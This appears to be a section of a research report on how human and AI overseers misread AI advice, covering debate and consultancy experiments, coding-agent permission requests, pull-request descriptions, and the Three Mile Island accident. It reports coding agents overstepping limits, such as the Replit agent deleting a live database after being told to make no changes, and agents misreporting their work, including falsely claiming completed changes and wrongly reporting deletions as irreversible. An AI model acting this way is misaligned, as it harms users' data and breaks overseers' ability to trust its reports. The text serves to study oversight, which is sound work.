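The experiments on confidence, explanations and refusals mostly showed people one kind of message at a time. In simulated oversight, they judge a whole case. A judge who knows less than an adviser uses the adviser's help to reach a verdict on a question whose answer the experimenters know. The experimenters can therefore count how often the judge is wrong even though the adviser was right. No other kind of experiment comes closer to measuring how much misreading harms oversight, though judges also make such errors for other reasons.

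Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the adviser could read. The adviser argued for an answer picked at random, so about half the time the adviser defended the wrong one. Judges could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, though more rounds slightly lowered their score, and software guaranteed that the adviser's quotations came from the story. Some advisers were people, most of them from a university debating team, and the others were GPT-4. The researchers called this arrangement consultancy and used it as a baseline for debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers before the same judge.

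In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) put similar questions to 21 judges, with GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o advise 68 participants on factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants doubted the scientific consensus on the disease.

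An adviser randomly assigned the true answer is truthful by luck, and it still picks its evidence to persuade. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) instead let the model give its own answer, which is closer to a fully honest message. In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The questions were on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

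| Adviser and subject | Wrong verdicts when the adviser was right | Wrong verdicts when the adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human, stories | about 12% | 40% |
| GPT-4, stories | 26% | 13% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, stories | at most about 11% | at least about 33% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 16% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5, law, medicine and Lojban | about 18% | 63% |

Several of these figures are calculated from published ones. For example, judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies for GPT-4-Turbo, and in 74% of those cases they had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser defending the false answer. At most 26% of the errors therefore followed true advice. If half the consultancies had a truthful adviser, judges were wrong in at most about 11% of those. For GPT-3.5, "right" refers to the model's direct answer, which sometimes differed from what it said in conversation.

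### What went wrong after true advice

GPT-4 is the exception in the table, because its judges did worse when it defended the truth. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 lying when it lied badly or when they drew good arguments for the other side out of it. When it was truthful, there was no lie to catch, so judges never quite stopped doubting it. On this account, the judges understood the model but didn't believe it. The evidence for the difference is also weak, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The percentages fit 10 wrong verdicts in 38 sessions with a truthful GPT-4 and 5 in 38 with an untruthful one.

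Weak evidence in GPT-4's messages could explain the errors just as well as the judge misreading them. GPT-4 supplied 169 characters of new quotation per round, out of 500 allowed, while human advisers supplied 402. It also kept repeating earlier quotations. If the judge had to guess in half the sessions with a truthful GPT-4, the guesses alone would have made 25% of the verdicts wrong.

Both research teams reviewed the wrong verdicts and labeled their causes. Khan and colleagues found that judges misread the exchange or overlooked key evidence in 11% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies and 25% of those in debates, or between 2% and 3% of all verdicts. In the debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran, judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the wrong verdicts, or about 6% of all debates.

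These are the most direct estimates of how often careless or mistaken reading led to wrong verdicts in the simulations, and they are fairly low. They probably miss some cases, because the researchers worked from transcripts and the judges' own explanations, and a judge who has misunderstood an argument may describe it confidently. The tags also group misunderstanding something with not noticing it, and they leave out misreadings that happened to end in a correct verdict.

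### Prior belief and deserved distrust

A judge can fully understand true advice and still reject it. They may already hold a firm opinion, or they may distrust the adviser, which is reasonable when half the advisers are defending falsehoods. Suppose honest advisers make a case with no visible flaw 90% of the time and dishonest ones do so 40% of the time. After such a case, the chance that the adviser is honest is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. In the running example, an overseer should accept only above 75%, so a judge who understood the whole case would still be right to check.

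The judges in these experiments had to pick an answer without being able to check it, and the adviser's answer was still the better choice if it had a 69% chance of being right. Warranted distrust of the adviser should therefore have lowered their confidence more often than it changed their verdict, unless something else also counted against that answer.

Rahman and colleagues recorded each judge's verdict before the adviser spoke, so they can partly separate the effect of prior belief from other influences. Judges kept a wrong first answer in 21 of the 83 sessions (25%) where a truthful adviser contradicted it, and abandoned a right one in 14 of the 135 sessions (10%) where a truthful adviser agreed with it.

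The judge and the adviser had started on the same side in those 14 cases, so stubbornness can't explain them. Misreading could, as could wavering or suspicion of an adviser who seemed too eager. The 15-point gap between the two rates is only a rough estimate of what prior belief added, because nobody assigned people their first answers, and those who began wrong may have faced harder claims. General attitudes to COVID-19 mattered less than one might expect. Truthful advisers corrected 72% of the initially wrong verdicts from people who doubted the consensus and 78% of those from people who accepted it.

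Recchia and colleagues can largely rule out that participants were right to distrust the model, because nobody had told it to defend a falsehood. Someone with no knowledge of law or Lojban had good reason to copy an adviser that was right 75% of the time. Yet participants scored 71% on average, significantly less than the model alone. The shortfall must have come from misplaced confidence in their own opinions, too much suspicion of the model, or misreading, but the study cannot show how much each contributed. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask participants what the model had claimed and how sure it seemed. None of the researchers behind these experiments report asking this, so none of the experiments can fully isolate misreading.

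### Research that confirmed the model's answer

The participants in that study had a median of seven minutes per question and nothing to check the model against. Recchia and colleagues designed a second study with conditions more favorable to oversight. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, moved the slider again, searched the web for about 20 minutes without using generative AI, and set the slider a final time. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

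Half the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the others. An extra group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing an AI answer, also got 73%.

Participants' slider ratings show that research raised the odds they gave to the true answer by a factor of about two on average. But it also raised their confidence in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, including among the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct verdict. The researchers suspect that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. For example, someone might look up a Lojban word, find that GPT-4 translated it correctly, and become more confident in the answer, even though the answer may depend on a different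 word.

Strictly speaking, this is a mistake about the evidence found on the web, not about the model's message. But it shows that a careful check can reinforce a false belief that began with the message. For example, an overseer who misread a report to mean that a full test suite passed might search the logs, find a dozen passing tests, and become more certain.

The group that saw no AI answer included the two best judges in the study, who scored 90% and 88%, ahead of all 106 main participants. It also included two of the worst, at 50% and 58%. Its scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answer and 6 for those who also had the research list. Copying GPT-4 every time would have earned exactly 75%, so the most likely explanation is that its answers pulled both strong and weak judges towards that score. This is only suggestive, because the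 group without AI answers had ten people, whom the researchers recruited separately.

It is still unclear what the best two did differently. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recordings of their searches, but it did no better than when asked the questions directly. In the first study, people with better numeracy scored somewhat higher (correlation 0.25). The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning it on 72 new questions. The most successful imitation raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That participant had held unusually long conversations, and the researchers think the benefit came from giving the model more steps to reconsider, not from skill at judging its claims.

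### Adding a second adviser

Debate is meant to protect judges against a dishonest adviser by giving them an honest one as well. On the COVID-19 claims, judges were right in 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies, where they heard from only one adviser. In consultancies, they were right 84% of the time when the adviser was truthful and 37% when the adviser was untruthful. Debate therefore made judges much more accurate than they were with a dishonest adviser alone, but less accurate than they were with an honest adviser alone.

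If a share s of advisers were honest, a judge with a single adviser would reach the right verdict with probability 0.37 + 0.47s. This equals the 70% accuracy of debate when s is about 0.7. Above that, the judge does better without the second adviser. The true break-even point is probably lower, because judges who knew that most advisers were honest would believe them more readily. An overseer whose model is honest nearly all the time therefore seems better off without a second model that always argues against it.

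The loss of accuracy was much smaller on the story questions. Judges of human debates were right 84% of the time, against about 88% with a truthful human consultant alone, and the two figures may have been almost equal in the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo. The honest side could often settle a story question with a verified quotation. When judges still chose the wrong answer, Khan and colleagues mostly blamed the honest side for choosing poor quotations (67% of cases) or for not answering its opponent (26%). They found 9% of these debates hard to follow even for an attentive judge.

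Hearing both sides may not help at all. Quanta Magazine describes a 2022 study in which people took a hard multiple-choice test with AI-written arguments for different answers, and the arguments did not improve their results. The order of speaking can also introduce errors. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that when debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

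In the GPT-3.5 study, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. They moved less towards the model's own answer than the other half did. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% without the arguments, which is not a reliable difference. Their stated probabilities were worse calibrated. Recchia and colleagues note a similar pattern in work by Kenton and others with AI judges, where an opposing adviser helped when the model being overseen was wrong, hurt when it was right, and gave no consistent benefit overall.

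### Asking the adviser questions

In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, human judges who could question the advisers were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to steer the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about. Misunderstandings that a question could clear up may have been rare, or judges may not have known which of their beliefs to ask about.

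Questioning a single adviser seems mainly to make the judge more cautious. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, extra rounds of questioning made both truthful and untruthful advisers less persuasive. Accuracy still rose, because the effect was larger for untruthful advisers. If nearly all the advice had been true, the same loss of trust would have lowered accuracy.

Questioning the model exposed some honest mistakes. Participants in the GPT-3.5 study reached the right answer in 72 conversations despite a wrong initial answer from the model. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from different lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would not expose a mistake that the model repeats consistently.

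In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people and a chatbot together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on general-knowledge questions, people were less likely to be right when they had asked the chatbot more than once. Asking again may not have caused the errors, since hard questions also prompt longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the original success came from people answering what they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest.

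In the GPT-4 study, the list of things to look up had a similar drawback. People who were given the list moved less towards the model's right answers but no less towards its wrong ones. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help a non-expert. Poorly designed prompts to be critical may therefore reduce people's trust in a model's good advice without helping them spot its errors.

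### AI overseers and elaborate traces

Companies increasingly have one model check another, and AI overseers can also respond badly to a truthful argument. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 19 tasks built from restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. An assistant recommends a restaurant that either meets every criterion or fails only one, and the overseer accepts or rejects the recommendation. If the restaurant fails a criterion, the overseer can always see the review that shows this.

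The researchers varied the account of how the assistant had reached its choice. Some overseers saw no account, some a four-step summary, and some a walk through each criterion. The most elaborate version added a claim to have double-checked one criterion, which was the violated one whenever the recommendation was wrong. A template produced all these procedural traces, so they were equally assured about good and bad recommendations and gave no evidence either way. The researchers also varied whether each review carried a label naming the restaurant it described. They analysed 4,551 judgments. Without labels, the five models together gave these results:

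| Trace | Errors caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| Step for each criterion | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Same, with a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 70% |

As traces became more elaborate, the overseers rejected more good work while still catching nearly every error. The common worry is the opposite, that an impressive trace will lead an overseer to pass bad work. The effect was strongest in Qwen3-Next, whose false alarm rate rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate one. False alarms also clearly increased in two other open models but changed little in two Claude models.

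Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the overseers became more willing to reject recommendations, not because they became worse at telling good work from bad. A manager who looked only at accuracy might buy a more capable model, when the remedy is to change how much doubt overseers need before rejecting. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58 while sensitivity hardly changed (2.42 and 2.68). The sensitivity figures are less reliable than the false alarm rates because the overseers caught almost every error. One more miss among the 285 faulty recommendations behind the last row would have cut sensitivity from about 2.7 to 2.3.

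If half of the recommendations were faulty, going from no trace to a step for each criterion prevented about 7 missed errors per 1,000 recommendations and added 105 false alarms. That change is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm, and in the running example it is three times as bad. A user also could not always have screened out the false alarms by asking the overseer how sure it was. Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good work and 95 when it rightly accepted it.

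With the most elaborate trace, labelling the reviews cut false alarms from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next and by 21 and 28 percentage points for the other two susceptible models. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting good work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This reason disappeared once the reviews were labelled. The unlabelled display had left that information out, so this reason wasn't a misreading of the trace.

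But even when every review had its label, false alarms still rose as the trace became more detailed. In about half of the remaining stated reasons, the overseer treated a criterion that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed. A longer list of checks may prompt an overseer to look for proof of every item and to read missing proof as a fault.

These results may not carry over to people. No human judged the same tasks, and Chen and colleagues had instructed the models to act as independent reviewers of an assistant that is sometimes wrong. A person with the same job might skim a long trace and assume someone had done the checking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with written explanations, people shifted the other way and became more reluctant to reject any answer. AI judges can also differ from people on the same case. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same claims as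 their human participants, with the same kind of advice. It reached the same verdict as the human judge in 68% of debates but in only 52% of consultancies, close to the 50% expected by chance.

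## Records from working systems: logs, work reports and accident inquiries

A company that runs a coding agent usually keeps records of the agent's messages and the overseer's decisions, and sometimes learns later whether the work was sound. It almost never records what the overseer believed, so the records seldom show whether a failure happened because the agent's message was wrong or because the overseer misread it or didn't read it. Accident inquiries in nuclear power and aviation offer better evidence, because investigators have questioned the people involved or listened to recordings of them.

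### Permission requests

Coding agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

An approval rate can't show how people reach their decisions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 ought to be refused. Three very different overseers could all approve 97% of them:

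| How the overseer decides | Bad requests refused, out of 30 | Harmless requests refused, out of 970 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and understands every request | 30 | 0 |
| Refuses 30 at random, without reading | about 1 | about 29 |
| Reads every request, but mistakes 30 harmless ones for the bad ones | 0 | 30 |

Anthropic thinks many users approve requests by reflex, though it grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. It also notes that users don't approve everything, since they reject 39% of the agent's plans. But a plan can be a poor idea without being dangerous, so even someone who read plans and command requests with equal care would probably reject more of the plans.

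Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. At some point in each tester's session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fall suggests inattention, since answering more requests shouldn't make a command harder to understand. (The people who got through 50 requests may also have been faster clickers from the start.)

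Some of the early approvals may have had causes other than inattention. Some testers may have read the command without knowing what it did. Others may have understood it but seen no reason to protect a test environment that held none of their work. The published results include only the approvals and refusals. Asking testers afterwards what they thought the command would do could have distinguished between these explanations.

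Many developers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

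People who read one kind of message carefully may not read another closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions this way, against 43% of those who hadn't. The first group was still more likely to do so after the researchers allowed for how much each group used agents.

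Many permission requests never reach a person. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Most of the evidence on permission requests therefore concerns requests that people didn't read, or barely read. How often people misunderstand the requests they do read is unknown.

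Anthropic's "auto mode" uses an AI overseer to block actions it judges to be dangerous. The overseer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own account of what it is doing. A version that also received the agent's messages and the output of its tools did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agent's messages were accurate, so the overseer may have accepted false excuses rather than misread true statements.

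The AI overseer let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the overseer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by taking "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. In these misses a model misread a person, as also happened in several cases in the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete the shared copies, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

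### Claims of completed work

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Most of these complaints are probably about inaccurate messages, but some could be misreadings. The survey can't distinguish the two because it recorded only the developers' side. For example, an agent might truthfully report that it had finished the login form, and a developer who assumed this included password resets might make the same complaint.

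Comparing the agent's words with its code avoids that problem. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests from five agents. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, with a description for whoever decides whether to accept it. A program scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the file types it mentioned had changed, and whether its language fitted the type of task.

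The program flagged 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, as clearly at odds with the code. On a sample that two researchers had labelled by hand, 74% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches, and it found only 55% of the mismatches in the sample. Yang and colleagues got their much higher figure for unsupported claims, 37%, by checking reports against the agents' own records. Gong and colleagues classified 432 flawed descriptions by hand. The most common fault was claiming changes that the agent hadn't made (45%), followed by leaving out significant changes (22%).

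People accepted 28% of the pull requests flagged for mismatched descriptions and 80% of the others. Much of that gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged requests and had only eight of them accepted. For the other four agents together, the acceptance rates were 62% and 82%. The lower rates for flagged requests don't necessarily mean that reviewers noticed false descriptions. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a change isn't empty and to look out for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the rejected requests were probably unfinished attempts that anyone would have turned down. Their statistical analysis still linked mismatched descriptions to lower acceptance after allowing for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

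Reviewers accepted 115 of the flagged requests. They may have inspected the code and liked it despite the description, accepted it without reading the description, or believed a false description. None of these would be a misreading. If a reviewer misunderstood an accurate description, that request would be among the 22,841 that the program did not flag, and nothing in the data would distinguish it from the others.

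Changes made during review show that somebody looked at the work, but not how they understood the agent's message. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 475 accepted pull requests written by agents and found that 214 (45%) had changed between submission and acceptance. One revision removed a section of the installation guide that the agent should have deleted along with the related code. A reviewer could have noticed the leftover section by reading the description, reading the code or trying to install the program.

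### Incidents involving agents

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the product and had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent then reported that the deletion couldn't be undone, but Lemkin tried to restore the data anyway and succeeded. Someone who understood the report perfectly would have given up on the database, because the report itself was wrong, whether the model was mistaken or dishonest.

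An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study once approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something else. This case is hard to classify because the published account doesn't include the wording of the request. The request might have described the action wrongly, or the interviewee might have skimmed or misunderstood it.

On another occasion, the same person refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee concluded that it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether it had. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent can also respond to a refusal by finding another way to finish the task, without bypassing the permission it was denied. If Codex did this, the interviewee mistook an acceptable change of method for disobedience.

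None of these surveys, logs and interviews contains a clear case of an overseer misunderstanding an accurate report from an agent. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the researchers and companies that collected this material generally didn't record how overseers interpreted particular messages.

### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The official inquiry reconstructed the first minutes in enough detail to identify a misreading:

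1. Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose.
2. A relief valve opened to let out steam and water, as its designers intended, and the reactor shut down a few seconds later.
3. Thirteen seconds after the pumps stopped, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close. The control system sent the signal to close it, but the valve stuck open.
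4. A lamp in the control room correctly showed that the system had sent the signal.
5. The operators took the lamp to mean that the valve was shut.

The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

The lamp's designers had wired it to the command, not to the valve's position, so it showed only that the system had sent the command. Anyone might have made the operators' mistake, but it was still a misreading by the definition used here. An overseer could make the same mistake when a coding agent reports, "I ran the command to update the website," which would be true even if the update had failed.

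The operators had other evidence that the valve was open. Under one of the plant's procedures, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the valve meant that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a small leak had kept that pipe close to 200°F for some time before the accident, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, reasoned that the pipe would still be hot from the valve's brief opening. Once the operators believed that the valve had closed, they could explain away the best evidence that it was still open. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants' own research had much the same effect.

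Misreading the lamp would not have destroyed the core by itself, because emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, enough to prevent the damage. The operators cut this to less than 100 gallons because a gauge showed water rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. They concluded that the whole system had plenty of water. The gauge was right about the tank, but the level was rising because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. The operators' training had encouraged this mistake by teaching them to keep the system from filling up completely.

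Operators in the same control room also missed two lamps showing that valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed. A maintenance tag covered one lamp, and an operator overlooked the other for reasons nobody has established. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. Other messages were faulty. The alarm printer ran more than two hours behind events, and several instruments went off their scales.

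A less careful account of the accident can hide the misreading. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants, writes in a summary that instruments "indicated to the plant staff that the valve was closed". Someone who read only this sentence would blame the accident on a wrong message. Readers need to know how the designers had wired the lamp to classify the accident correctly.

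Investigators could reconstruct what happened because they had three kinds of evidence. They knew the state of the reactor, partly from a data recorder that the reactor's supplier had installed temporarily and never removed. They knew from the plant's design what the lamp indicated. They also had the operators' testimony about what they had believed. The operators testified after the accident, when they knew what had gone wrong and had reason to defend themselves, but their actions that morning support their account. Logs from coding agents can supply the first two kinds of evidence, but companies would have to ask overseers what they believed.

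### Read-back in aviation

Air traffic controllers and pilots use a procedure called read-back to check for misunderstandings before they can do harm. When a controller tells a pilot to descend to 8,000 feet, the pilot repeats the instruction, and the controller compares the reply with what they meant. If the pilot answers "6,000", the controller corrects it. Read-back also leaves a recording of what the pilot apparently heard, so researchers can count errors without waiting for accidents.

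Analyses of recorded American radio traffic in the 1990s found that pilots read back fewer than one instruction in 100 incorrectly, and that controllers corrected many, but not all, of these errors. For example, if pilots misheard 10 instructions in 1,000, every mistake showed up in the read-back, and controllers caught seven, read-back would reduce uncorrected errors from 10 to three.

The measured rate only approximates the rate of misreading, because it counts errors in repeating instructions. It includes pilots who hear an instruction correctly but misspeak when repeating it, and leaves out pilots who repeat every word correctly but misunderstand the instruction.

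That second possibility is the main obstacle to using read-back with AI models. Radio instructions are short, follow standard phrasing and often contain numbers, so repeating them exposes many of the likely mistakes. A written report stays on the screen and can't be misheard. The programmer in the billing example could copy out "all tests I ran pass" accurately and still believe that all 400 tests had run.

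A useful read-back would have to reveal what the overseer had concluded. Before releasing the change, the programmer might have to enter the number of tests that hadn't run. If the programmer entered zero, software could check the test log and show that the correct number was 388. This is probably safer than asking the agent whether the programmer has understood, since a model that tends to agree with its users might accept a wrong answer. At Three Mile Island, too, it would have been better to ask operators what the lamp measured, because nobody would have corrected an operator who repeated "valve closed."

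Read-back also takes effort. Pilots repeat instructions and controllers listen for mistakes because their jobs require it. Anthropic estimates that permission requests can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If each request came with a question, developers who already approve requests without reading them would soon find ways around it. It would make more sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo. None of the studies described above tested whether this would reduce misreading of AI agents.

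### Misreadings that leave no trace

Accident reports are written after something has caused harm, so they leave out most of the misreadings that caused none. Suppose 1,000 misreadings like the one in the billing example lead to 20 faulty releases, and investigators study five of those releases. Those five cases would make it look as if misreading always causes harm, when it did so only 2% of the time. They also wouldn't show how many of the AI's reports people had understood correctly.

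Large datasets can have the same bias. Anthropic looked only at sessions that its safety system had already flagged, and found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those where people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those under auto mode. A developer who misunderstood a harmless request would probably never appear in that sample.

Some harmful misreadings go unrecorded because they cause no accident to investigate, such as when an overseer wrongly doubts a model's report and redoes sound work. Incident collections therefore contain far more cases of misplaced trust than of misplaced doubt. They may also favour false reports over misread ones, because a model's false account of a deleted database makes a better story than a person's misreading of a true account.

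Even when someone investigates a harmless misreading, the lesson may not reach other operators. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same supplier as Three Mile Island. The operators interfered with the emergency water supply, apparently because they relied on the rising level in the pressurizer. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they shut a backup valve about 20 minutes later, so there were no serious consequences. The supplier and the regulator investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do in the same situation. Eighteen months later, the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with their reactor at 97% power.
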